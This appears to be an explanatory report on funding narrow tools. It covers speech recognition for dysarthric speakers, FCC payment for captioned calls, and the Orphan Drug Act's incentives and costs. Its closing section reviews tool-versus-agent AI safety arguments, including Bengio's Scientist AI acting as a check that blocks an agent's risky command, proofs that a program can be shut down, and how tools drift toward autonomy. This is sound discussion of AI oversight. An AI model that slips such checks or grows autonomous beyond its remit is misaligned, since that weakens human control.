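A shortage of recordings explains part of the gap for people with speech disabilities. Until 2023 the largest suitable public collection in English had 22 hours of speech from 16 people. Between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rate fell by a factor of five for typical speech but only by a factor of three for dysarthric speech, according to Zheng and colleagues.

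The University of Illinois launched the Speech Accessibility Project in 2022 to collect more recordings of people whose disabilities affect their speech, with funding from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies compete in phones, computers or voice assistants, and all of them need software that recognizes their customers' speech. If one of them had paid alone for a public collection, its rivals could have used the recordings for free. Because they split the bill, each gets the full collection for part of the cost. Other developers can also use it if they sign an agreement.

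Zheng and colleagues ran a competition using 415 hours of the project's recordings from 524 people. The final test used 50 people whose voices were not in the training data. Without extra training, the best version of Whisper had an error rate of 17.82%. The winning team fine-tuned a free NVIDIA model on the project's recordings and reached 8.11%. A later version of Whisper did worse than the one it was meant to replace, with an error rate of 22.81%, so people with speech disabilities cannot count on every general improvement to help them.

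These results probably overstate the systems' accuracy. The organisers capped each recording's error rate at 100% and scored it against whichever of two reference transcripts gave the lower rate. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the speech. Even among them, the winner's accuracy varied greatly between speakers, so an average error rate below 10% includes some people whose speech the program still transcribed badly.

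The project has since grown to 959 speakers, according to *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026). The same paper tested whether models that handle both sound and text do better when given a clinical description of the speaker. For now, recordings seem to help more than these descriptions. After fine-tuning, one model did equally well with a correct description and a wrong one, and another gained only slightly from the correct one.

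A toolmaker can also adapt a model to a single person. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) cites Project Euphonia, a research project that found fine-tuning on one speaker's recordings can substantially reduce errors for dysarthric and accented speech. The project has also released open-source tools for recording phrases and fine-tuning an open model on them. The model and tools are free, but the recordings must come from the speaker.

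The competition's recordings are in North American English and cover five conditions, which do not include deafness: Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles.

### Public payment for captioned calls

Americans who have trouble hearing on the telephone can read captions of what the other person says while they listen. A public fund covers the whole cost. Phone companies pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and the fund pays captioning companies by the minute, as the FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) explains.

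At first every call needed a human assistant, who usually repeated the caller's words into a speech recognition program. In 2018 the FCC allowed companies to caption calls automatically, but it paid them the same rate either way. According to a Federal Register notice, the FCC cut that rate from $1.95 a minute in 2017–18 to $1.30 in 2021–22 because it had been paying far more than the service cost.

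Automation lowered costs again. In 2023 a minute of captions cost companies about $0.60 if a computer wrote them and $1.04 if an assistant helped. At $1.30 a minute, a company made about 70 cents on automatic captions and 26 cents on assisted ones, so it had a reason to drop the assistants even if customers preferred them. Automatic captions rose from about 15% of minutes in mid-2021 to 74.6% in 2023. Companies that let customers choose used assistants substantially more than companies that decided for them.

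In 2024 the FCC set separate rates. The later figures in the table come from the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2025 and 2026).

| Year (July to June) | Automatic captions, per minute | Captions with an assistant, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Not yet in use | $1.95 |
| 2021–22 | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| 2024–25 | $1.17 | $1.35 |
| 2025–26 | $1.05 | $1.40 |
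| 2026–27 | $0.95 | $1.45 |

The new rates still gave companies an incentive to automate. Companies expected automatic captions to cost $0.65 a minute in 2024, and captions made with an assistant to cost $1.32. At the first year's rates, that left a profit of 52 cents on an automatic minute and 3 cents on an assisted one, or 24 cents if the assistant's wages were high enough to earn a supplement. The gap has probably narrowed since, because the automatic rate has fallen by another 22 cents.

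Neither rate depends on how accurate the captions are. The FCC acknowledged research suggesting that automatic captions may be less accurate for some voices, but it decided to change the rates without waiting for an agreed quality standard. Three organisations of deaf and hard-of-hearing people had asked it to require every company to let customers switch to an assistant during a call, according to Rolka Loube's *FCC Seeks Comment on a Petition to Require a Communications Assistant Option* (2024). They also wanted the FCC to finish setting clear standards.

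The fund also supports a service for callers with speech disabilities, in which an assistant repeats what they say. It costs $10.30 a minute in 2026–27, more than ten times the rate for automatic captions. Many states pay a flat fee for relay services of this kind, so each minute is expensive when there are few calls. A program that reliably understood these callers could save much of that money, but its developer would profit only if the FCC agreed to pay for it.

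### Where money is still short

Basic captioning does not look underfunded in 2026, at least for clear speech in widely spoken languages. Developers give away dozens of good models, and further spending on easy recordings achieves little. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) presents one of the year's leading systems, which beat its closest rival on clearly read English audiobooks by 0.16 percentage points, or fewer than two words in a thousand. Few caption readers would notice the difference.

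Fine-tuning on the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings removed almost ten errors per hundred words, about 60 times as many. Far fewer people have dysarthria, which explains why companies concentrate on everyone else. But the value of a correction also depends on how good the captions already are. A transcript with 1.2% of its words wrong is no more useful than one with 1.3%, while reducing errors from 18% to 8% could let other people follow what someone says.

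Underfunding is therefore more likely in the hard cases, though the evidence is incomplete. Nobody has compared the cost of collecting more recordings with what better captions would be worth to the people concerned. Five large companies also funded work on one hard case without a mandate, because they saw enough benefit in sharing the cost. The argument for public money is stronger where no such group has formed, as may be true for deaf speakers and many small languages. Those cases mainly lack recordings and transcripts, which any developer could use once someone had paid for them.

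Independent testing has the same problem. Every buyer would benefit from knowing how well captions work in a noisy room or with an unusual voice, but a captioning company has little reason to pay for a test that might favour its rivals. The FCC's fund needs $1.56 billion in 2026–27 for all its relay services, including sign-language interpreters. In 2024 an expert group was still recommending more research on how to measure the quality of the captions the fund pays for.

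## What the Orphan Drug Act achieved and what it cost

Developing a drug costs roughly as much for ten thousand patients as for ten million, so companies have little reason to work on rare diseases. Captioning tools for people with unusual speech have much the same problem. The United States passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 to make drugs for rare diseases worth developing, and economists have had four decades to study how companies responded.

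### What the Act offers

Earlier regulation had made the problem worse. Since 1962, American law has required companies to run clinical trials showing that a new drug is effective as well as safe. *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* (Alonso Ruiz, Large and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies then abandoned drugs whose sales would not cover the cost of trials, including some that doctors already knew worked. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) cites a congressional survey that found only ten drugs for rare diseases had reached the market in the decade before the Act.

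The Act's main push incentive is a tax credit for clinical trials, which was 50% for most of the Act's history. A company that spent $10 million on trials could take $5 million off its tax bill and deduct the other $5 million from its taxable income, like any business expense. Alonso Ruiz and colleagues put the total saving at about 70% of trial spending. Congress cut the credit to 25% in 2017.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, also gives grants for trials, advises companies on how to design them, and waives its fee for reviewing the results. The waiver was worth $1 million per application in 2008, according to The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25*.

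The pull incentive is seven years of exclusive sales. For seven years after approving a drug, the FDA will not normally approve another company's version of it for the same disease, although a rival can still sell a different drug for that disease. Congress first offered exclusivity only for drugs without a patent, then extended it to patented drugs in 1985.

### From unprofitable drugs to rare diseases

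At first, a company could get these benefits only if it had no reasonable expectation of recovering the drug's cost from American sales. This test made economic sense because it directed the money to drugs that companies would not otherwise develop, but it was hard to apply. A company had to forecast the costs and sales of a drug it had not finished testing, then persuade officials that it would lose money. Yin reports that observers blamed the difficulty and expense of this for companies' negligible response to the Act. Some historians cited by Alonso Ruiz and colleagues suspect another motive for changing the test, namely that companies did not want officials looking through their accounts.

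In 1984 Congress added a simpler route, under which a drug qualified if it treated a disease that affected fewer than 200,000 Americans. The FDA's orphan drug office had proposed 100,000, but legislators wanted to include multiple sclerosis, narcolepsy and Tourette syndrome. A government inspector later called the threshold an "arbitrary ceiling" (cited in Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019, *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*). It has stayed the same while the American population has grown by more than 90 million, so a disease must now affect a smaller share of people to qualify.

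Officials can check the number of patients much more easily than a profit forecast, but a drug's expected revenue also depends on its price. A drug for 5,000 patients can bring in $1 billion a year if insurers pay $200,000 a year for each patient. Its developer would have had trouble passing the 1983 test but easily passes the 1984 one. By combining the patient threshold with exclusivity for patented drugs, Congress in effect assumed that no drug for a rare disease could make money without help.

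### How much of the increase came from the Act

The FDA approved 274 orphan drugs between 2006 and 2015, compared with ten in the decade before the Act. Such counts, often cited as proof of the Act's success, overstate its effect because much else changed over the same period. Scientists finished sequencing the human genome in 2003, which made it easier to find the causes of rare diseases and to identify small groups of patients who might respond to a drug. Until then the FDA had granted fewer than 100 orphan designations a year, each qualifying a drug in development for the Act's benefits. In 2017 it granted 476. Insurers also became willing to pay far more for each patient, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended insurance to more people and abolished lifetime limits on payouts.

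Alonso Ruiz and colleagues add publicly funded research, patient groups and several other laws to the possible causes. Yin found that the number of new trials for rare diseases was already rising steeply before 1983. A count of approvals before and after the Act cannot separate its effect from these.

Yin used a comparison group to get closer to an answer. Of 1,177 uncommon diseases that doctors had recognised since about the time of the Act, he found 1,023 that stayed below 200,000 patients and 148 that stayed above. He then counted the new clinical trials that companies started for each disease every year from 1981 to 1994. Research on the slightly more common diseases, his comparison group, would have benefited from most of the same scientific and economic changes, but not from the Act.

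Suppose, with invented figures, that trials for rare diseases rose from 100 to 200 a year while trials for other diseases rose from 100 to 120. Without the Act, trials for rare diseases would presumably have risen to 120 as well, so the Act increased them by about 67%, from 120 to 200. Yin's actual estimate in the 2006 working paper was 68%. Alonso Ruiz and colleagues give 69% for the version he published in 2008.

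In the three years after Congress introduced the patient threshold, companies started an estimated 182% more trials than they would have without the Act. The effect then fell by more than half. Yin suspects that companies began with drugs they had already discovered but had not thought worth testing. The Act also spread research to more diseases. New trials covered 61 of the rare diseases in the three years before the change and 111 in the three years after.

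Diseases with more than 100,000 patients kept most of the benefit. For rarer diseases, the number of new trials roughly doubled at first but then fell considerably. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) describes the lasting effect on the rarest diseases as limited to a one-time addition to the stock of drugs. The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant in the working paper, so the evidence for this contrast is weaker than the summary suggests.

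There is a good economic reason to expect the contrast, though. A tax credit lowers the cost of developing a drug but does not raise the revenue from selling it. Suppose a drug costs $100 million to develop, including $60 million for trials. A 50% credit on the trials reduces the cost to $70 million. A company that expects to earn $80 million from sales, after the cost of making the drug, will now develop it. If the disease is so rare that the company expects to earn only $20 million, it still will not. Even a credit for the full cost of the trials would leave it $20 million short.

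Yin also studied six diseases, including AIDS, that lost their rare status when they grew past 200,000 patients. New trials for them fell by 30% compared with similar diseases. This supports the main finding, because the diseases passed the threshold at different times, so an event that affected all drug research in a single year could not easily explain the drop. However, six diseases are a small sample, and companies replaced some of the lost trials with trials for smaller subgroups of the same patients.

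The main comparison has other weaknesses. Yin had only three years of data from before 1984. If the Act led companies to move money from slightly more common diseases to rare ones, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the total increase in research. Yin attributes the increase to the tax credit because most orphan drugs could get a patent anyway, but exclusivity arrived at almost the same time for the same diseases, so the data cannot fully separate the two effects. Many trials also fail, so the 68% increase in trials does not imply an equal increase in drugs.

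The 2017 cut to the tax credit let researchers test the effect of the credit by itself. Yang's master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction* (2022), compared changes in the number of drugs in development before and after the cut. The number of orphan drug candidates fell relative to a comparison group, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. The sample was small, the period was short, and drugs take many years to develop, so the credit could still matter a good deal or no longer matter much.

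### Diseases that still have no drug

Fermaglich and Miller (2023), both of the FDA's orphan drug office, reviewed the Act's first forty years in *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*. They counted 6,340 designations between 1983 and 2022. Of these, 882 (14%) led to at least one approval, and the approved drugs treat 392 diseases. Researchers estimate there are 7,000 to 10,000 rare diseases, so only about 5% have an approved drug. At least 85% have never had a drug designated for them.

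The share of patients with a treatment is probably higher than 5%, because companies have more reason to work on the less rare diseases. But an approved drug may only relieve symptoms, so the share of patients with a good treatment could still be low.

Research is also spread very unevenly across diseases. The 54 diseases with the most designations, 5% of those with any, account for 46% of designations and 37% of initial approvals. Cancers account for 38% of both, while 442 diseases have only one designation each. Some of the most heavily researched diseases still have few approved treatments.

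| Disease | Designations, 1983–2022 | Designations that led to an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 185 | 4 |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 183 | 14 |
| Multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) | 130 | 19 |
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | 119 | 5 |
| HIV | 92 | 23 |
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 78 | 0 |

The FDA designated 78 drugs for glioblastoma as orphan drugs and approved none of them. Some may still be in trials, but the main difficulty is plainly not a shortage of companies willing to try. Thousands of other diseases have no designated drug, and scientists may not yet understand some of them well enough to propose one. A tax credit for trials does not help until someone has a drug to test, and Fermaglich and Miller call for continued funding of the basic research that comes earlier.

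HIV has more successful orphan designations than any other disease, but the FDA no longer considers it rare because more than 200,000 Americans now live with it. Drugs designated while HIV was rare could keep their benefits as the market grew.

### Paying for drugs that companies would have developed anyway

The tax credit goes to every company that runs a qualifying trial, including those that would have run it without help. Yin's estimate gives a rough idea of how many such trials there were. Suppose companies would have started 100 trials without the Act and started 168 with it. If all 168 received the credit, about 60% of the subsidised trials would have happened anyway. If each trial cost $10 million and the credit refunded half, the government would have given up $840 million in tax to get 68 extra trials, or about $12.4 million for each one.

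That could still be worthwhile if the extra trials led to valuable drugs. The money paid for the other 100 trials passes from taxpayers to companies and their shareholders rather than being destroyed, but the government has to raise other taxes or spend less elsewhere. When Yin wrote his working paper, the federal government forecast that the credits would cost nearly $1 billion over ten years. Companies claimed an estimated $2.3 billion in 2017 alone.

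Bagley and colleagues argue that inframarginal drugs have become a bigger problem since the 1980s, mainly because prices have risen. The median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in 2015, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. Kalydeco, a cystic fibrosis drug, works on a mutation that only 4–5% of patients have, so perhaps 1,500 of the about 30,000 people with the disease in the United States could benefit. Its manufacturer still reported $700 million in revenue from the drug in 2016. Insurers pay such prices because the patients often have no alternative and because a drug for so few people adds little to an insurer's total costs.

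Trials can be cheaper too. On average, trials of orphan drugs enrol about a third as many patients as other trials, and the drugs are approved about three months sooner. An orphan drug may also never face generic competition, because its market is too small to attract other manufacturers. Only 27% of the orphan drugs that Bagley and colleagues examined had generic competition, compared with 50% of other drugs. A company that expects to keep its monopoly for decades has less need of a subsidy to start developing a drug.

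Using claims from a large American health insurer, Bagley and colleagues found that orphan drugs' share of spending on branded drugs rose from 7.3% in 1995–2005 to 20.6% in 2006–2016. The exact percentages are uncertain because the data leave out manufacturers' rebates to insurers and most drugs given in hospitals. The increase also doesn't measure what the Act cost, since part of it paid for drugs that would have existed without the Act, and part bought treatments that patients badly needed. But it does show that many orphan drugs can now be sold at a profit.

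*The US Orphan Drug Act*, an earlier review of 352 approved drugs, found that at least 9% had become blockbusters, meaning drugs with sales of $1 billion or more a year. High sales are imperfect evidence that a drug would have been developed without the subsidy. Some companies may have expected modest sales and needed the subsidy to go ahead, even if it looks wasteful now. Bagley and colleagues do not estimate how many of today's orphan drugs would have been developed anyway, and they accept that there would be fewer without the Act.

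The Act may also leave patients with drugs backed by weaker evidence. Koong, Irvin and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration*, compared 185 orphan drugs with 183 others that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023. The agency relied on an average of 1.5 studies per orphan drug and 2.4 per non-orphan drug. On average, 34% of an orphan drug's registered studies were randomised, compared with 63% for other drugs. Large randomised trials are hard to run when patients are few and scattered, so much of this gap would exist without the Act. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in the number of safety warnings issued after approval.

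### Splitting common diseases into rare ones

A company with a drug for a common disease can qualify for the Act's benefits by testing the drug on a small subgroup of patients. Yin gives the example of Spheramine, an experimental treatment for Parkinson's disease. Far more than 200,000 Americans have Parkinson's, but fewer than 200,000 have its late stages, and the FDA designated Spheramine as an orphan drug for those patients. If it had reached the market, doctors could have prescribed it to anyone with Parkinson's, because they may legally prescribe a drug "off-label", meaning for a use that the FDA has not approved. The company may not advertise such a use.

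By June 2003, 40% of orphan designations were for conditions not on Yin's list of long-recognised diseases. Some of these reflected scientific progress. For example, two patients with the same cancer may have different mutations and need different drugs. Yin therefore looked for patterns that scientific progress would not explain.

If companies were dividing diseases into subgroups to get the tax credit, they would have no reason to divide a disease that was already rare. They would gain the most from diseases just above the threshold, where a subgroup small enough to qualify might still include most of the patients. For a very common disease, the credit would be worth less than the sales they lost by being unable to advertise to patients outside the subgroup. Companies that only wanted to target drugs more precisely would have no reason to stop dividing diseases at 500,000 patients.

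The data mostly fit the first explanation. After the Act, trials for qualifying subgroups rose 462% more for diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients than for more common ones. When the six growing diseases lost their rare status, trials for subgroups of their patients rose 285%. Doctors also prescribed drugs approved for a subgroup of a common disease several times as often as other orphan drugs approved for a similar number of patients, which suggests that many prescriptions went to people outside the subgroup. One test was inconclusive, as Yin found no significant difference between common and rare diseases in how much subgroup trials increased.

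Yin estimates that about 25% of the new trials the Act generated were for artificially divided diseases. He calls the subsidies for these trials waste, which is too strong for some of them. At least 10% were probably trials that companies would have run anyway under another label, so the public got nothing new from them. The rest may have been additional trials of drugs for fairly common diseases, which Congress did not intend to subsidize but which could still benefit patients.

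Companies have more ways to divide diseases now than in 1994, when Yin's data end. Between 2009 and 2015, 16% of orphan approvals were for groups of patients defined by a biological marker, such as a mutation. Cancer drugs are well suited to this because doctors can classify a tumour by its organ or its genes. The leukaemia drug Gleevec is approved for seven orphan uses.

A company can also seek orphan approval for a drug it already sells. Of 489 orphan drugs approved by the end of 2017, 68 (14%) were first approved for a common disease. Bagley and colleagues suggest checking whether doctors used such a drug more after its orphan approval. If so, doctors probably learned something from the new trials; otherwise, the company may have collected the benefits for confirming what they already knew.

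The FDA approved Humira for rheumatoid arthritis in 2002, and it later became the best-selling drug in the United States. It also gained four orphan approvals. After the approvals for juvenile arthritis and childhood Crohn's disease, spending on Humira barely changed among patients with those diseases. But after the FDA approved it for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, those patients' share of Humira spending rose from about 1% to 3.5% within a year. Humira's orphan approvals thus seem to include both gaming of the Act and useful research. The unchanged spending doesn't prove waste, since a trial in children could have helped doctors choose a safer dose without increasing sales.

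### What seven years of exclusivity adds

Most orphan drugs have patents that outlast the Act's exclusivity period, though companies often describe exclusivity as the most valuable part of the Act. Exclusivity outlasted the patents for 50% of orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, 35% of those approved in the following decade, and 18% of those approved from 2005 to 2014. One study that Alonso Ruiz and colleagues cite estimated that exclusivity extended the protection of new orphan drugs by only 0.8 to 0.9 years on average.

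These figures may understate its value. Rivals can challenge a patent in court or design a product that avoids it, whereas the FDA itself enforces exclusivity by turning rivals away. A company can also earn a new seven-year period for each additional rare disease its drug treats. According to another study in the same review, a quarter of orphan drugs had two or more designations, and seven drugs had accumulated at least two decades of exclusivity. The new period covers only the new use, but a rival may find it awkward to sell a copy for some of a drug's uses and not others. Investors seem to value the incentives as a whole, since share prices rose by an average of 3.36% when companies announced a designation.

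Exclusivity matters most for old drugs that no longer have a patent. Doctors had used amifampridine for about 30 years to treat two rare diseases that weaken the muscles. Two companies then put it through formal trials and obtained orphan approval in the European Union, where exclusivity lasts ten years. The price rose from $1,600 to $60,000 a year. The trials had some value because they provided evidence that doctors had lacked, but patients already had the drug.

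For many other drugs, ending exclusivity would not lower the price much. *Reconceiving orphan drug market exclusivity as a conditional public-law entitlement* (Quan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a Dutch study of orphan drugs whose exclusivity had expired. Of 28 conventional drugs, 39% had no generic version, and eight of the nine drugs made from living cells had no equivalent competitor. Where competitors did appear, prices fell only to 66% of their original level. Small markets limit competition even without exclusivity, so critics who blame high prices mainly on exclusivity are probably wrong about most orphan drugs.

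### The case for keeping the incentives

Defenders of the Act point to how the drugs have helped patients. Half of the orphan drugs approved in the United States work in a way no earlier drug did, a much higher proportion than among other drugs. Drugs that correct the underlying defect in cystic fibrosis have significantly lengthened patients' lives, and some of the drugs that made HIV survivable received the Act's incentives. The director of the FDA's orphan drug office told The Scientist that without those incentives "many drugs never would have been developed".

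The high proportion of new kinds of drug counters the criticism that companies use the Act mainly to relabel old products, but it doesn't show that each success depended on the Act. Kalydeco was the kind of breakthrough that the Act's defenders have in mind, but its price was high enough that a company might have developed it without a tax credit. Yin's comparison is better evidence for their position because it estimates how much research would have happened without the Act.

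The search for new uses for orphan drugs is another argument for the Act. Chambers, Clifford and colleagues (2023), in *Follow-On Indications for Orphan Drugs Related to the Inflation Reduction Act*, looked at 280 orphan drugs that the FDA first approved between 2003 and 2022. By April 2023, 63 of them (23%) had gained a total of 152 new approved uses, 92 of them for rare diseases. The FDA had put about 80% of the new uses through a faster review, which it generally reserves for serious illnesses and unmet needs. These numbers suggest that many later approvals are not just attempts to collect the Act's benefits twice, although the researchers did not measure how much patients gained.

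An approval can matter even when doctors already prescribe a drug for the disease, because insurers may refuse to pay for expensive off-label treatment and doctors may lack reliable evidence about the dose. Bagley and colleagues therefore judge a new approval by whether the knowledge gained from the trials is worth the tax credit and any increase in price.

Defenders also reject the complaint that rare diseases now take too much of the industry's attention. Orphan drugs made up half of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023, and critics worry that companies are neglecting common illnesses such as Alzheimer's disease. Fermaglich and Miller reply that about 95% of rare diseases still have no approved drug. That figure shows a great need, but spending another dollar on Alzheimer's research could still do more good. It also doesn't show that the existing incentives are the way to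 get drugs for the remaining diseases, which still have none after forty years of those incentives.

*The US Orphan Drug Act* finds what it calls commercial and ethical abuses, but concludes that Congress should reform the Act and keep the incentives, including all seven years of exclusivity. This position is reasonable if reform can remove payments for drugs that companies would have developed anyway, without discouraging development of the others. That is difficult in practice because the FDA cannot easily tell which drugs would have been developed without the incentives. The 1983 test failed for the same reason.

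### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes have made orphan status more valuable in the United States. In 2022 Congress allowed Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, to negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs, but exempted drugs approved for only one rare disease. Chambers and colleagues warned that a company might then avoid testing its drug on a second rare disease, because approval for that disease would end the exemption.

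A law passed in July 2025 extended the exemption to drugs for several rare diseases, as long as they have no approval for a common one. Medicare has to wait a number of years before it can negotiate a drug's price. For orphan drugs that later gain a common use, the law starts that wait at the first approval for a common disease rather than the drug's first approval of any kind.

KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025) describes how a change to Medicare's price negotiation rules affects Keytruda, a cancer drug on which Medicare and its patients spent $5.6 billion in 2023. The FDA approved Keytruda as an orphan drug for melanoma in September 2014, and for a common type of lung cancer 13 months later. Those 13 months no longer count towards the waiting period before Medicare can negotiate the drug's price, so Medicare must delay negotiation by at least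 a year. If negotiation would have cut the price by 22%, the average in the first round, a one-year delay costs about $1.2 billion at 2023 spending levels.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first estimated that the change would cost Medicare $4.9 billion between 2025 and 2034. In October 2025 it raised the estimate to $8.8 billion because it had left out the cancer drugs Keytruda, Opdivo and Darzalex. The cost could range from $6.7 billion to $10.9 billion, depending on how Medicare treats different versions of the three drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*. KFF calculated that $8.8 billion was close to 10% of what the government had expected to save through negotiation. That percentage is now out of date, because CBO reported in 2026 that the savings had been smaller than it first projected.

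BioCentury's *CBO confirms unexpected costs of Orphan Cures Act* (2025) describes the gains to the makers of the three cancer drugs as an unintended windfall. These gains are a clear case of paying for inframarginal projects. Merck had already tested Keytruda and sold it for a decade, so delaying negotiation cannot have persuaded it to develop the drug. The wider exemption may still encourage companies to test other drugs on additional rare diseases, but it is too early to measure that effect. The exemption also gives the maker of a drug with only orphan approvals a new reason not to seek approval for a common disease, since that approval would eventually expose the drug to negotiation.

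Congress narrowed exclusivity slightly in January 2026, limiting it to the use that the FDA approved rather than the whole disease. If a company has approval to treat only adults, for example, its exclusivity no longer prevents a rival from winning approval to treat children with the same drug. The question of what exclusivity covers had arisen in a lawsuit by Catalyst, which sells amifampridine in the United States.

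Quan and colleagues go further, proposing that exclusivity be a legal status that a company keeps only while it meets public health obligations, rather than a kind of property that it earns once. Regulators could then adjust how long exclusivity lasts and what it covers. The proposal is mainly for China, which introduced exclusivity of up to seven years in January 2026 and requires companies to commit to supplying the drug in return. The European Union has also reached political agreement on replacing its standard ten years with different periods for different drugs.

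Under conditions of this kind, regulators would not have to predict whether a drug would make money, as the 1983 test required, because they could look at its sales and price after launch. However, companies decide whether to develop a drug many years before launch, and they will give less weight to a reward that a regulator might later take away. When Congress considered weakening the Act's incentives in the 1990s, designations and approvals fell, according to research that Alonso Ruiz and colleagues cite, although an economic downturn may have contributed. A company would need to know the conditions in advance, such as the level of sales at which its exclusivity would end. Even then, the conditions would have little effect on a drug with a long patent or a market too small to attract a competitor.

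## Are narrow tools safer than general systems?

Some people want more money for narrow AI tools not only to help the tools' users, as Congress subsidised orphan drugs to help patients, but also because they think such tools are safer than the general systems investors prefer. Their safety argument draws on a debate about tool AI that began in 2012, although several of the systems proposed in that debate are not narrow.

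### From Google Maps to Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned about superintelligent machines, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it doesn't try to bring about a goal. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought that a much more powerful AI could work in the same way.

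A program that only gives advice can still do harm. A driver can see whether a suggested route makes sense, but a manager who asks for a plan to cut a hospital's costs might receive 4,000 changes to rotas and contracts, a few of which would endanger patients. If she has no time to check them all, being able to refuse the plan does not protect those patients. Karnofsky's safeguard works best when people can check the advice, which is easier when the job is limited in scope.

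Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the single agent with its own goals that most writing on superintelligence had imagined. These services would be a large collection of systems that each do a particular job, and some would develop new AI systems. If a hospital needed software to read a new kind of scan, one service might gather the images, another train the model and another test it. The collection could eventually do almost any task, even if no single system in it could. In a talk published by Effective Altruism, Drexler said that agents would be useful products of this technology but not central to it.

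Of the early proposals, Drexler's is the closest to a world of narrow tools. It would need a great many tools, and he expected automated development to make that practical. But companies have since built general models first and derived many services from them.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that AI systems are most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants humanity not to build such systems. The chapter *Engineering the future* describes what companies could build instead.

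| Properties | Aguirre's example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Generality only | A small language model |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| Generality and intelligence | A passive "oracle" that answers questions |
| All three | AGI that acts on its own |

A driverless car would also have two of the properties, since it is autonomous and good at its job but can only drive. Aguirre expects systems with two properties to be more useful than those with one, but also riskier and much harder to manage. He acknowledges that tools can be dangerous, comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Both can kill, but the chainsaw does nothing until someone picks it up.

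Aguirre also wants any tool with some autonomy to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide in other fields where accidents kill people. One method is to prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as always allowing a person to shut it down. Programmers can do this for short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will extend it to much longer ones. But a proof covers only what someone has stated precisely, and "a person can switch it off" is far easier to state precisely than "it will not mislead the person".

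He accepts that doing without AGI would delay some medical advances, but argues that people can still build it later, once they know how to do so safely, whereas they could not undo a catastrophe. Someone with a fatal illness might not survive the delay, so the strength of this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how long the delay lasts.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, proposed a "Scientist AI" with several colleagues in 2025. It would explain the world and answer questions about it, but have no goals and take no actions. One part would produce theories to explain the evidence, and another would use those theories to calculate how probable an answer is. When the evidence fits several theories, the system should keep all of them in its calculations, which makes it less likely to be confidently wrong.

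A Scientist AI could also act as a check on an agent. Suppose an agent is about to run a command on a hospital's computers, and the hospital will accept at most a 2% chance of losing patients' records. The Scientist AI gives 70% weight to a theory in which the chance is 1%, and 30% to a theory in which it is 40%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%, so the Scientist AI blocks the command. Software that used only the more probable theory would have allowed it. But the check fails if the Scientist AI never considers a theory in which the command is dangerous.

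Karnofsky and Bengio would both limit what an AI system does, not how much it knows. Bengio's Scientist AI would need broad knowledge and might cost as much to train as a frontier model. A government persuaded by Bengio could spend its whole budget on a Scientist AI and nothing on captioning, so the case for tool AI only partly supports narrow tools.

### Why tools become agents

Even if tools are safer, companies may not leave them as tools. The writer Gwern Branwen made this objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A person who has to approve every step becomes the slowest part of the system. Software that trades shares in thousandths of a second would be useless if a trader had to confirm each purchase. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which experiment to run or which document to read next, while a tool is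 limited to the data people give it.

Judging by Menlo Ventures' account of business spending on agents, the market in 2026 mostly supports the economic half of this argument. Frontier labs also use agents themselves. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, including that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business.

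The claim about intelligence holds only for some tasks. ESMFold2 takes no actions, yet it predicts protein shapes far better than OpenAI's general models do. Language models also get much of their knowledge from predicting human-written text, before any training as agents. Choosing its own experiments would do little to improve a captioning program.

The maker of a narrow tool might still have a reason to turn it into an agent. A customer who buys captions for meetings might pay more for software that also emails the minutes and books the next meeting. The tool could become fairly autonomous through a series of such features, each of which seems sensible when the company adds it.

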